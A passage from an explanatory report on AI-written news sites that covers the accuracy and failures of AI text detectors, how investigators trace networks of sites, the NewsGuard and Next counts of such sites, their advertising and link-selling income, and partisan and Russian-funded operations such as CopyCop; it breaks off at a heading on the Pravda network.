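Detectors vary widely, so these results do not apply to the whole industry. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reported that other detectors in the same test got every text wrong.

Detectors agree less on recent news, for which there is no record of who wrote each article. The audit *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero classified 108 of the "AI" articles as human and 10 of the "human" articles as AI or mixed. Either Pangram wrongly flags more real-world news than the tests suggest, or GPTZero misses about a fifth of AI articles. The low false positive rates on older news make the second explanation more likely, but this comparison cannot confirm it.

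### Where detectors fail

The most serious weakness is that a detector that recognised text from older models can miss text from their successors. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. Each model reduced an abstract to its main points and then expanded them into a new paragraph. Content farms do something similar with copied news, so the test is also relevant to AI-written news sites.

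The detector Pangram 3.3.2 flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts as AI-written, but it missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open model from Meta. The researchers also trained their own detectors, whose accuracy collapsed at a few model releases instead of declining steadily. These were mainly releases where the new model's vocabulary differed sharply from that of earlier models. Running 23 specialised detectors together caught nearly all the AI-written abstracts but wrongly flagged about one human abstract in eight.

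Companies can fix such gaps by retraining their detectors. Soon after GPT-5.4 was released in March 2026, Pangram 3.2 classified 66% of that model's abstracts as human, according to *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026). Its accuracy on them improved considerably after an update in May. A count of AI-written sites that relies on one detector may therefore fall after a popular new model appears and rise after the detector's next update, even if the number of sites hasn't changed.

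Detectors also miss some AI text that imitates a real author's style. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on passages of about 500 words by three leading models. With a basic prompt, the detectors missed at most 2 of 297 passages. When the models imitated a real author using five samples of their work, Pangram missed 10%, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Pangram missed a quarter of the imitations of scientific writing but only 4% of the imitations of blog posts. The test did not include news articles.

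Results conflict on how well detectors work after AI text has been run through a "humanizer", a tool that paraphrases it to look human. Jabarian and Imas found that the humanizer StealthGPT hardly affected Pangram but made GPTZero miss about half or more of the AI texts in most genres. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that Pangram's high scores for AI text largely disappeared after humanizing. A detector that works against one humanizer evidently won't necessarily work against others.

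Short texts give a detector less evidence. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram missed 22% of news passages under 50 words written by Claude Opus 4, and GPTZero missed 44%, though these rates appear to come from only nine passages. *SnapJudge* (2026) found that Pangram 4's detection rate in scientific writing depended strongly on length. This limitation matters more for headlines and social media posts than for articles of several hundred words.

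Texts that people and AI wrote together are hard to classify, partly because there is no agreed definition of AI prose. In some test collections, a human article counts as AI prose if a model changed 2% of its words, while Pangram requires more editing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on essays from before ChatGPT. Both wrongly labeled very few of them "AI", but made noticeably more errors if "mixed" also counted as AI use. A survey of news sites can therefore give quite different results depending on whether it counts "mixed" articles as AI use.

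Most of this evidence concerns English. Visokay and colleagues tested texts in nine languages and found that Pangram 4 caught 71% of the non-English AI text, while the open version caught 36%. So detectors may miss more of CopyCop's output in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili than in English.

### Tracing a network

Investigators can also look for technical traces that sites share. This works even if the text can't be recognised as AI-written, and it can uncover human-written sites that belong to the same operator.

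Registration records show when someone registered a domain, even if a privacy service hides their name. Local newspapers in different states have no reason to register on the same day, so a batch like CopyCop's 120 sites in three days is suspicious. Security certificates, which browsers use to make an encrypted connection to a site, can also link sites. The organisations that issue them record them in public logs, and a single certificate sometimes covers several domains. Shared hosting is weaker evidence, because a commercial server may carry thousands of unrelated sites.

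Advertising accounts are more informative because they show where money goes. Sites that use Google's AdSense service carry an account number in their code, and ad revenue from two sites with the same number goes to the same recipient. Among the sites where He and Govindan found AdSense numbers or similar sales tags, 12.2% shared one with another site in the sample. The largest group consisted of 18 AI-written sites that together had more than 290,000 posts. Each site covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited all of its articles to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait. About a quarter of the groups also included sites that were not mainly AI-written, so some owners apparently use AI on only some of their sites.

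Source code can reveal connections between sites that carry no advertising. Researchers He and Govindan found 32 sites with the same design and the same three distinctive strings in their code. None had ads, but all linked to sites in a Russian network whose members pay for links to improve their search rankings, which suggests how the operator made money. A shared publishing program or template would be much weaker evidence of a connection, because thousands of unrelated sites use the same one.

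Investigators can also check whether a site's reporters are real by searching for their portraits elsewhere on the web, looking for earlier work under the same names, or calling the newsroom. Any single link between sites may have an innocent explanation, such as a web designer who reuses code for several clients, so investigators look for several links that support the same conclusion.

### The NewsGuard and Pangram system

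In March 2026 NewsGuard and Pangram Labs launched a service that identifies AI-written news sites. Pangram's detector flags news and information sites where a substantial portion of the content appears to be AI-generated, and NewsGuard's analysts review each result to remove false positives. Advertisers and technology companies can license the continuously updated list of confirmed sites.

This design addresses several of the problems above because it classifies whole sites and uses analysts, who can recognise a misleading template or a translated newspaper. But the analysts review only what the software flags, so they cannot catch the sites it misses. The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information* noted that the true number of sites is probably much higher than the number listed. The announcement did not define "a substantial portion" or give an error rate for the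 combined process.

The announcement also left out one condition of NewsGuard's fuller definition, a lack of significant human oversight. Without that condition, a newspaper whose editors check AI drafts but do not disclose them could qualify. Classification therefore depends heavily on how the analysts judge oversight, which no detector can measure.

### Falsehood, partisanship and ownership

Detectors respond to a text's style, which doesn't show whether its claims are true, so someone still has to check those claims against their sources. An AI-written summary of a council meeting can be accurate, while people forged the documents behind CopyCop's most successful stories. Emi and Spero warn that detection is not a reliable way to establish whether news is true.

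Detection software also can't identify partisanship. It would classify both Prism News, which generally avoids partisan content, and The Wire by Acutus, which seeks influence, as machine-written, and it would classify a partisan site with human writers as human-written. To identify a political purpose, a researcher has to examine which subjects a site covers, whom it attacks, when it publishes and who pays for it.

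An article's text also does not identify the site's operator. Desai and colleagues found that the best models could identify the company behind 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but at most 35% of those by models from eight other developers. Even a correct identification reveals only the tool, which millions of people may use. NewsGuard has linked 358 sites on its list to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation, but such links require evidence from outside the text. Technical traces can help investigators find the operator, but they may lead only to a web designer, a reseller or a false name. The South Florida Standard's code led reporters only to a company, whose founder then acknowledged that the site was his.

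## How many such sites exist

NewsGuard and the French online news outlet Next keep the two main lists of AI-written news sites. In July 2026, NewsGuard's list had 3,749 entries in 16 languages, while Next's had more than 15,000 in French alone. Both lists include only sites found by searching, so their totals are minimums. An increase can reflect more sites or better searching.

### The two lists

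Jean-Marc Manach compiles Next's list. *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) traced the list's growth and gave NewsGuard's latest total. NewsGuard's earlier totals appeared in iTnews' *AI powering clickbait news sites*, MediaPost's *NewsGuard To Track AI-Generated Misinformation*, The Guardian Nigeria and The Decoder's *NewsGuard identifies nearly 1000 unreliable AI bot websites in 16 languages*.

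| Date | List | Sites | Languages | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | NewsGuard | 49 | 7 | iTnews |
| Later in 2023 | NewsGuard | 150 | not given | MediaPost |
| Early 2024 | Next | about 70 | mainly French | Waugh |
| February 2024 | NewsGuard | 713 | 15 | The Guardian Nigeria |
| 2024 | NewsGuard | nearly 1,000 | 16 | The Decoder |
| Autumn 2024 | Next | about 250 | mainly French | Waugh |
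| December 2024 | Next | more than 500 | mainly French | Jordaan |
| February 2025 | Next | 1,000 | mainly French | Jordaan |
| July 2025 | Next | more than 4,000 | mainly French | Waugh |
| March 2026 | NewsGuard | 3,006 | 16 | Sadeghi and colleagues |
| July 2026 | NewsGuard | 3,749 | 16 | Jordaan |
| July 2026 | Next | more than 15,000 | French only | Jordaan |

Much of the early growth in these counts probably came from more searching. According to MediaPost's *AI-Generated News Sites More Than Double*, NewsGuard's total more than doubled within two weeks of its first count. Such a jump is more likely if analysts had just begun to look than if operators had launched that many sites in that time. Manach came across his first examples through Google Alerts, and his list grew when his students joined the search and again when fact-checkers from the newspaper Libération did.

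The same problem affects NewsGuard's recent growth rate. In March 2026 NewsGuard said that its total had more than doubled in a year, which means it added at least 125 or so sites a month on average. It put the current rate at 300 to 500 a month. Operators may have been creating sites faster, but NewsGuard had also just begun using Pangram's software to find candidate sites. The list gained 743 sites between March and Jordaan's article in mid-July, or about 180 a month. If Jordaan's figure was already two months old, the rate would be about 370 a month, within NewsGuard's range.

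Random samples of the web are better evidence that the growth is real. The researchers He and Govindan sampled sites from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly copies a large part of the web, and dated each site by its earliest archived page in their sample. AI wrote most of the text on 2.0% of the sites that first appeared in the second half of 2022 and on 25.0% of those from the first half of 2025. The share fell to 20.9% for early 2026, but they suspected that their detector was missing text from newer models. News sites probably share this trend, but the figures cover English-language sites of every kind, including those of plumbers and clinics, so they can't be used to count news sites.

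The ad measurement company DoubleVerify found more than five times as many low-quality AI sites in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, according to *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026). Traffic to such sites quadrupled. If both figures cover the same group of sites, average traffic per site fell by at least a fifth.

### Why the French list is longer

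Next's list is four times as long as NewsGuard's mainly because Manach searches by owner. Once he finds a suspicious site, he can use registration records, legal notices and shared advertising accounts to find all the others its owner runs. NewsGuard's list can grow only as fast as its analysts can review sites. Manach says he also checks sites himself, but his list grew by about 11,000 in a year, or 30 a day. He could hardly have investigated each one from scratch, so he was probably adding whole networks.

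Manach told Jordaan that fewer than 300 operators, mostly one-person or very small businesses, had launched more than 75% of the sites. That averages at least 37 sites each. Only about 100 of the operators manage more than 20 sites, but he said that some networks exceed 10,000. If one such network is entirely on his French list, a single operator accounts for about two-thirds of the list.

Many of the sites in these networks belong to link farms, which exist to raise other sites in search results by linking to them. Some also aim to get a client mentioned in chatbot answers, a practice called generative engine optimisation (GEO). A link farm can have thousands of sites without any regular readers, so the number of operators is a better measure of how many people have entered the business than the number of sites.

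The two lists also use different criteria. NewsGuard applies four conditions, while Manach weighs several clues together, such as how many articles an author publishes in an hour, whether that author exists, and whether the articles have the heavy formatting typical of chatbots. He doesn't use AI text detectors because he considers them too error-prone. His approach can catch a site whose text would fool a detector. However, he keeps the full list secret, partly because operators move to new addresses when someone exposes them, so other researchers cannot easily estimate how often he is wrong.

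Human review matters with either approach. In *Machine-Made Media*, Hanley and Durumeric (2023) searched 15.46 million news articles for chatbot phrases such as "as an AI language model" and found them in 570 articles from 280 sites. Forbes had the most, with 32, and the Daily Mail had 29. Many of these articles were probably stories about ChatGPT that quoted it. Without human review, an automatic search would have listed both publications as suspected AI-generated news sites.

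Dead sites inflate both totals if the lists keep them. NewsGuard gives the number of sites it "has identified" to date, which suggests a running total. He and Govindan could no longer load pages from 926 (8%) of the 10,996 mostly AI-written sites they had detected. Sites can also stay online after their owners stop publishing. Brown Brothers Media halted publication across its network in September 2026, "for now, at least", according to *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026). Its sites would still count in a list of all sites that have ever existed, but not in a list of those publishing now.

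France may also have more of these sites than other countries. From 2023, early adopters there sold YouTube tutorials on using AI to "hack" Google Discover, and by 2025 some French operators were telling Manach that the market was overcrowded and that they were looking abroad. But the list exaggerates the difference because Manach searched hardest in French. It has only about 1,500 sites in English, just over 200 in German and 130 in Spanish. Visokay and colleagues sampled web pages of all kinds and estimated that 32.8% of English-only pages contained AI text in August 2026, compared with 17.0% of pages with no English, so English-language AI news sites are unlikely to be only a tenth as common as French ones.

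NewsGuard's list, in which an analyst has checked each entry, supports the claim that several thousand such sites have existed in 16 languages. If Manach's judgements are sound, Next's list supports a much higher minimum and shows that few people run most of the sites. Neither list can show how many sites are online today or how countries compare.

### AI text in other news

Ordinary news outlets also publish AI-written articles, and researchers have measured this since before ChatGPT's release. Hanley and Durumeric trained their own detector and ran it on articles that 2,015 mainstream and 1,059 unreliable news sites published between January 2022 and May 2023. The share of articles flagged as AI-written rose from 0.88% to 1.39% on the mainstream sites and from 0.39% to 2.22% on the unreliable ones. The sites with the fewest visitors had the largest increases.

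The detector wrongly flagged about 1% of human-written articles in a test, so the percentages it flagged mean little on their own. The rise on unreliable sites is more convincing. In January 2022, the detector flagged only 0.39% of articles on those sites, including false positives. If its false positive rate there stayed the same, false positives cannot explain the additional 1.8 percentage points. The true increase may have been larger, since the detector missed about 36% of articles ChatGPT had rewritten.

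Results for individual sites need more caution. The detector flagged 26.3% of articles from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in April 2023, but it had already flagged 16.0% in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT's release. Some feature of the paper's English prose, or an older form of automation, must explain much of the 2023 figure, rather than ChatGPT.

By the summer of 2025, AI text was common in American newspapers. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* reports that Pangram flagged 9.1% of articles, 5.2% as wholly AI-generated and 3.9% as a mix of human and AI writing. The flagged share was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. It was 8% for articles in English and 31% for those in other languages, mainly Spanish. The researchers collected articles through RSS feeds, so they missed papers without a working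 feed.

They also checked the facts in 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written, and found at least one invented claim in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second. Counting content farms therefore misses some of the unreliable AI text that readers encounter. The boundary between content farms and newspapers is also unclear, since one newspaper in the sample, the Argonaut, was entirely AI-generated, with invented reporters.

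Content farms produce far more AI content than newspapers do. The newspaper sample contained about 9,800 fully AI-generated articles from three months. More than 40 French media companies took legal action against a single AI site that, according to Jordaan, was copying about 6,000 articles a day, enough to match the newspaper sample's total in less than two days.

More recent estimates vary. *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026) estimated that a language model had rewritten or revised about 2.5% of news items at three Turkish newspapers between 2023 and January 2026, with no clear trend. A rate this low and steady could be largely detector errors. Visokay and colleagues estimated that about 24% of pages across the web contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. That share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year in the two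 years before.

Estimates for the whole web depend heavily on method. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) used the same open version of Pangram on 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl and flagged about a tenth of recent ones. Visokay and colleagues' figure for English-only pages was about three times as high. They corrected for text that the detectors missed, while Pew reported the share that its detector flagged. Lists of sites built up by searching call for even more caution than these estimates, which differ this much despite using large random samples from the same archive.

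### What share is partisan

Neither NewsGuard nor Next says how many of its sites have a political purpose. The closest figure is the 358 sites that NewsGuard has linked to the pro-Russian operation Storm-1516, which made up 12% of its list in March 2026. Including other partisan operators' sites would raise that share, but NewsGuard follows Storm-1516 closely, so its list probably overrepresents that operation's sites. Manach says most of the sites he tracks exist to make money from advertising.

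He and Govindan found no clear financial motive for 13.8% of the mostly AI-written sites in their sample that published articles as their main business. Many of these looked like hobby projects, new sites or abandoned domains, and covered subjects such as bird care and board games. Some partisan sites carry advertising, so 13.8% is not a strict upper limit on the partisan share. Still, both figures suggest that partisan sites are a minority, perhaps around a tenth of the total.

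NewsGuard's widely repeated count of partisan sites posing as local news outlets in the United States combines sites that people wrote, sites that filled templates with public data and sites that used language models. In June 2024 the count was 1,265, slightly more than the country's 1,213 daily newspapers. Metric Media's network, which predates ChatGPT, had more than 1,100 sites and must account for most of the total. According to The Decoder, NewsGuard had also identified 167 sites with ties to Russia that posed as local media and spread AI-generated disinformation. If the American count includes all 167, they make up 13% of it.

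The comparison with newspapers is also misleading because it counts a template site with no staff the same as a daily paper with a newsroom. It shows how cheap it had become to imitate a newspaper, even before most operators used AI, but not that Americans saw more partisan imitations than real newspapers.

The numbers support the supply view that AI-written news sites are multiplying quickly. They give less support to its political warnings, because most of the sites appear to be commercial and a few hundred people run most of the French ones. Traffic per site fell in DoubleVerify's data, as sceptics would expect if readers' attention does not grow with supply. The link farms offer some support for the machine-audience view, since their owners build them for search engines and chatbots, though usually to sell something.

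Partisan sites can matter in a particular election even when they are a small share of the total. A network like the one Huo described days before the 2026 midterms would barely change a worldwide total of thousands, but it could supply much of what is available online about one candidate.

### How to settle the total

A first estimate could come from comparing the two existing lists. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. If one list has a sites, the other has b, and m sites are on both, the estimated total is

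total ≈ a × b / m

Suppose NewsGuard lists 500 French sites and Next lists 15,000. If 450 sites appear on both, the estimated total is about 16,700. If only 100 do, it is 75,000. A third party could remove sites that do not meet a common definition, then compare the lists without publishing either. The estimate would probably be too low, because both lists are more likely to include conspicuous sites, which increases the overlap.

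A random sample would be more reliable, but it would have to be very large. Visokay and colleagues sampled from a list of roughly 90 million domains. If 15,000 of those were AI-written news sites, that would be one in 6,000. A simple random sample of 100,000 domains would contain about 17, give or take 8. A sample of a million would contain about 167, give or take 25. If 12% of those were partisan, researchers would have only about 20 partisan sites to study.

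Researchers could reduce the work by using cheap software to pick out sites that look like news outlets, then running an accurate detector on 15 or more articles from each. Human reviewers would check the results and some of the sites the software rejected, to estimate how many it missed. Visokay and colleagues' design shows how to sample heavily from rare groups and then weight the results to represent the whole web. For each site, the reviewers should record whether it is still publishing, who owns it and whether it promotes a party, candidate or state. The researchers would need to repeat the study several times a year with an updated detector, because sites can appear and vanish within one election campaign.

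## Who pays for the sites and what they get for it

Advertisers, political groups and governments all fund these sites. Advertisers pay for page views, so commercial operators need clicks. Political groups pay for favourable stories and often pay again to promote them to voters. Russian military intelligence has reportedly paid for fake news sites and for a server to run a language model.

### How a page view becomes money

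A commercial operator usually starts by opening an account with an ad network, such as Google's AdSense, and pasting the network's code into the site's pages. When a reader opens an article, the code sends the network a request that includes the ad slot's details, the page's address and whatever data the network has on the reader. The network offers the slot in an automated auction. Each advertiser's software bids according to how well the reader fits the advertiser's target audience, and the winning ad appears while the page is still loading. The network keeps a share of the price and pays the rest to the operator.

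In programmatic advertising, a brand chooses the type of reader it wants to reach, and its ads can appear on sites it didn't choose. It can exclude sites it knows about, but an operator can register a new domain for about $10. In 2023, in *Funding the Next Generation of Content Farms*, NewsGuard identified 141 brands whose programmatic ads were funding AI-written news sites. The figure shows that well-known companies were paying for such sites early on, but it doesn't measure how much they spent or how many ads they ran.

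The sites that Google Discover recommends earn money from ads that load after a reader taps a headline in the feed and reaches the site. Discover itself does not pay them. Waugh reported that these ads run through Google's AdSense, so Google takes a share of the advertising revenue on sites that its own feed recommends. Jean-Marc Manach, the journalist who compiles the French list, believes that at least two site owners have become millionaires. His estimate concerns the most successful operators, so it is weak evidence of what a typical one earns.

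A rough calculation shows how little traffic an article needs to pay for itself. The automated site that a 404 Media reporter commissioned cost $365.63 to set up and published 53 articles in one day. At that pace it would publish about 19,300 articles in a year, which spreads the set-up cost to 1.9 cents an article. If ads bring in R dollars per 1,000 page views, an article that cost c dollars breaks even at

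page views = 1,000 × c / R

Drew Chapin's 17 sites largely failed with search engines and averaged about 12 visitors a page, which is a useful estimate of the traffic an unsuccessful article gets. Ad rates vary widely by country and subject, so the table uses three assumed rates.

| Assumed ad income per 1,000 views | Views needed to recover 1.9 cents | Income from 12 views | Views needed to earn $2,000 |
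|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 19 | 1.2 cents | 2,000,000 |
| $5 | 4 | 6 cents | 400,000 |
| $10 | 2 | 12 cents | 200,000 |

Even Chapin's traffic would recover the set-up cost at any rate above about $1.60 per 1,000 views, although hosting and model fees would raise that threshold. At $5 per 1,000 views, an unsuccessful article earns only six cents. Manach says a success in Discover can earn thousands of dollars in a day, and a single $2,000 day brings in as much as 33,000 unsuccessful articles.

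Because their income depends on rare hits, operators have reason to publish a lot and to choose headlines that people find hard to ignore. Manach saw Discover recommend false stories that French grandparents would no longer be able to give money to their grandchildren, that a 25,000-year-old pyramid lay under a mountain, and that a giant predator resembling a dodo had been found under the Antarctic ice. Only the first is about government policy, but all three serve the same commercial purpose. Rewriting articles can also create falsehoods by accident. NewsGuard traced a viral hoax about the suicide of the Israeli prime minister's supposed psychiatrist to an AI-generated site that had rewritten a satirical article.

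### Selling links

Other operators sell links. Search engines treat a link from one site to another as a sign that the second site is worth visiting, so companies will pay for links that might raise their rankings. The buyer supplies a web address and perhaps a phrase, such as "car insurance". The operator publishes an article that links the phrase to the buyer's page. An operator can sell hundreds of these links on one site, and an operator with many sites can sell the same client a link from each.

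Operators in this business sell their sites' standing with search engines. An old domain with a newspaper's name and a steady supply of articles is worth more than a new one, even if nobody reads it, so operators have a reason to take over real titles. According to Waugh, some of the French sites employed journalists until the owners replaced those journalists with AI without telling readers. Manach also found that a journalist and media trainer had published ten of the sites.

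Link sales don't show up in traffic figures. A site with no readers may therefore be profitable, so a lack of readers is not evidence that the operator has a political aim or wants to influence language models.

### Metric Media's clients

Political clients buy a wider range of services. Columbia Journalism Review's *The nonprofits and PACs that spent $14 million on the Metric Media* (2024) traced about 25 payments to companies in the network in 2021 and 2022. The money came from four non-profit organisations and four political action committees (PACs), which raise money to support or oppose candidates.

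| Payer | Backers or ties | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoration of America, a non-profit | Shipping magnate Richard Uihlein | $4.6 million | Research and consulting |
| Restoration PAC | Uihlein | $1.78 million | Production and consulting |
| People Who Play by the Rules PAC | Uihlein | $1.18 million | Websites, text messages, consulting |
| Saving Arizona PAC | Technology investor Peter Thiel | About $240,000 | Mostly printing and postage |
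| Defend Texas Liberty PAC | Oil and gas billionaire Tim Dunn | $57,075 | Advertising |
| Franklin News Foundation and Institute for Citizen-Focused Service | The Koch donor network; former Trump officials | $1.3 million | Marketing and public relations |
| Metric Media Foundation | Part of the network | Nearly $5 million | Publishing and distribution |

The headline figure of $14 million overstates what outsiders paid directly. Nearly $5 million came from the Metric Media Foundation, a non-profit inside the network. In 2022 the foundation passed $3.4 million of its $3.6 million revenue to the network's for-profit companies. Without the foundation's payments, the total is about $9 million, and a single client paid half of that for "research & consulting". The filings do not show how much of the money went toward articles.

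The network helped Restoration of America create a story and also covered it, a combination that an ordinary advertiser could not have bought from a newspaper. Restoration of America was putting every state's voter rolls online so that people could search them for fraud, a method that election officials called flawed. One of the network's companies built the website and requested the records from officials, and the network's news sites then published hundreds of stories about the project.

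The network's Texas sites also ran more than 50 stories featuring Donald Huffines, whom Dunn's PAC supported against the state's governor in the 2022 Republican primary. Huffines came third with 12% of the vote. The candidates in Arizona and Illinois for whom Thiel's and Uihlein's PACs had paid the network also lost, though the losses do not show whether the coverage won them any votes.

This evidence about funding does not show that a language model wrote the articles. Nearly all of the two years came before ChatGPT's release, and the automated stories contain errors typical of templates. More than 650 stories concerned grants to local election offices from a charity that Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, funded. For a South Carolina county where the Democratic share had fallen, the template produced the headline "After Zuckerberg donations, Democrat support in Jasper rises -3% in 2020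 election" because the software inserted a negative number into a sentence written for a positive one.

### Star Spangled Media

A group that runs a news site may also gain legal advantages, because American campaign finance laws exempt the press from some disclosure rules. Star Spangled Media, a company that promotes Democrats, tried to use such an exemption in Arizona. In 2022 it ran the Main Street Sentinel, which spent more than $1.4 million on ads on Meta's platforms and was online for less than a year. In March 2024 it set up the Morning Mirror. Two months later, lawyers from a leading Democratic election firm asked Arizona's regulator to confirm that the company did not have to make financial disclosures under the state's Voters' Right to Know Act.

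The regulator tested whether a party, candidate or political committee owned or controlled the company, and whether the company was acting as a news organisation when it published the articles. It accepted the company's assurance on ownership. But the site published very little and disclosed nothing about its editing, so the regulator could not tell whether its political articles went through the same process as the rest. It therefore declined to grant the exemption, but did not rule that the company was campaigning.

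The Tow Center then found signs of a sponsor. The Morning Mirror's ads promoted Democrats in 34 state legislative districts in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Forward Majority, a super PAC that works to elect Democrats to state legislatures, had named 31 priority districts in those states, and the ads covered 29 of them. The three states have 533 districts, so a random 34 would include about two priority districts (34 × 31 / 533). The overlap is weaker evidence than this comparison suggests, because any Democratic group would concentrate on close races.

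Image file names are evidence, but not proof, that the super PAC Forward Majority paid for the site. The site's advertising agency, SBDigital, had left client pages open to the public, and 22 of the ads there used images whose file names began with "FwdMaj". Forward Majority was also an SBDigital client, but the agency could have reused one client's images for another. Neither Forward Majority nor SBDigital responded to the Tow Center's questions.

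The agency's pages show that, of 53 ads with a matching article, SBDigital uploaded 46 before the article appeared, one of them 18 days earlier. The articles seem to have existed mainly to give the ads something to link to. Many ads carried the label "Michigan Local News" or its equivalent, so even voters who didn't click saw what looked like a news headline favouring a candidate.

A set of 11 Michigan ads about abortion rights cost between $5,900 and $6,989 and appeared on Facebook at least 555,000 times, at about $11 per 1,000 appearances. If one appearance in 100 led to a click, each visit would have cost just over a dollar. A content farm earns a fraction of a cent from a visit, so only a sponsor with an aim other than profiting from visits could afford to buy readers this way.

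By 20 August 2024, Star Spangled Media had spent $88,938 on ads for a site with 119 articles, or about $750 an article. The articles were cheap to produce because many reused text from candidates' own websites. The evidence suggests that people wrote or copied them, since the site's metadata credits almost every article to someone with the same name as SBDigital's director of creative design. A language model would have saved the sponsor very little, because most of the money went to reaching voters.

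### One Nation's sites in the 2026 Senate races

Republicans used a similar method in the 2026 midterms. Legum (2026), in *Dark money group backing Senate Republicans launches network of fake news sites*, identified six sites run by One Nation, a non-profit that works with the super PAC of Senate Republicans. The sites were the Alaska Navigator, Maine Policy Updates, Ohio Pulse, Iowa Voice, the Peach State Post in Georgia and New Hampshire Daily, all in states with important Senate races. Meta requires political ads to name whoever paid for them, and the ads for all six sites named One Nation as the payer but not as the sites' owner. The Alaska Navigator disclosed its ownership only in small, faint type at the bottom of its pages.

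By early August, One Nation had spent between $198,900 and $274,640 on Meta ads for the sites, mostly since June. This was a small part of its budget, as it had given more than $70 million to the super PAC during the same election cycle. In return, it could present campaign messages as reporting. In one ad, Alaskans read that Senator Dan Sullivan supported a "new bill" against fentanyl trafficking. The only legislation mentioned in the linked article was an act that had become law in July 2025, and Sullivan was not its sponsor or an original co-sponsor. An Iowa Voice article about farmers' fear of the estate tax quoted no farmers and omitted that the tax affects 0.3% of farms. Some of the sites' attacks matched those in One Nation's television ads.

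Legum's findings about how One Nation filled the sites do not show that it used AI, though AI may have written some of the campaign articles, which carry no bylines. The Alaska Navigator's domain dates from March 2026, but the site had an article dated January, which made it look more established. Its source code showed that someone had added the article with FakerPress, a tool that fills websites with dummy content. Such tools are common in web design and do not require a language model. The Peach State Post copied the full text of a story from 11Alive, an Atlanta news outlet.

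In these three American cases, the evidence about money is much stronger than the evidence about AI. The Wire by Acutus publishes machine-written text, but who funds it is disputed. The operator of 37 sites that promoted Democratic House candidates in 2026 was unknown when Huo reported on them. Journalists can more easily identify groups that buy political ads, because platforms publish the payers' names. Operators who rely on search engines and chatbots for their audience leave no such record.

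### Who backs CopyCop

CopyCop, which other researchers call Storm-1516, is the clearest case with evidence of both AI authorship and state funding. Its operators left instructions and model messages in published articles, and Recorded Future later found that John Mark Dougan had described the method. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, he complained that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news. He said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to retrain Western models on, and mentioned an uncensored version of Meta's Llama. In a French television interview that June, his screen showed a script that used Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer.

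CopyCop sites rewrite stories quickly. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) traced an Epoch Times story of 16 May 2024 about the Mexican border to two CopyCop sites. By the next day, both had published versions with different headlines and text, but the image files still carried the original headline.

Dougan has given varying accounts of his role. In a rebuttal that Recorded Future (2024) summarised, he said he owned a group of newly exposed domains but denied that they were part of a Russian operation. When NewsGuard asked him about 139 French-language sites, he replied, "I've never heard of those sites", according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's biggest disinformation machine isn't RT—it's run by a Florida ex-cop* (2025). The same article cited an October 2024 Washington Post report that the GRU, Russian military intelligence,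 funded Dougan. He reportedly received his instructions through Valery Korovin, who runs the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank. The GRU allegedly also paid him to create and manage an AI server in Russia. The European Union sanctioned Dougan in December 2025.

In November 2026, hackers published an archive from Dougan's computers. It includes chats, emails, documents and a simulation of the program he built to mass-produce articles with AI. Hock (2026) reported in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* that the archive confirmed the think tank's funding. During 2022 and 2023, an associate named Yuri Khoroshevsky regularly sent Dougan proof of payment for running his fake websites. Earlier media reports had identified Khoroshevsky as a member of GRU Unit 29155, which carries out sabotage and political influence operations. Lyndell (2026)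 reported in *Johnny on the spot* that Khoroshevsky worked under cover as a deputy director of the think tank.

A hacked archive can contain forgeries, and this one came from an anonymous source who said it was incomplete. Bernhard (2026) explained in *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* that reporters had checked samples and compared them with other data where they could. One person confirmed sending Dougan an email that appears in the archive. The contents also agree with the earlier reporting on the GRU, which makes the attribution considerably stronger than when it rested mainly on technical traces and unnamed officials.

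The payment records date from 2022 and 2023, before CopyCop produced most of its AI-written articles. They show that a suspected intelligence officer handled bills for Dougan's fake news sites, but not what anyone paid for the network's later expansion. The claim that the GRU funded the AI server comes from the Washington Post and the US Treasury.

The operation seems to have been cheap, at least judging by Dougan's income. When he applied for Russian residence in July 2022, he had to show that he had 165,000 roubles, a little under $2,000, and a friend sent him 70,000 of it. Lyndell wrote that by 2026 he was complaining of meagre earnings and threatening to move to Belarus. CopyCop registered more than 300 domains in 2025, which at about $10 each would have cost slightly more than $3,000. Hosting, forged videos and influencers would have added to that, but even a very small organisation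 could have afforded the sites themselves.

CopyCop's sponsors also accept having less traffic data than a business would need. The network's early sites shared one installation of Matomo, software that counts visitors, which helped Recorded Future connect them. After Recorded Future exposed the network in May 2024, the operators left Matomo off their new sites and lost their detailed traffic figures. A commercial operator needs such figures to learn which headlines attract readers, but CopyCop could do without them because social media influencers brought its audience.

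### The Pravda network

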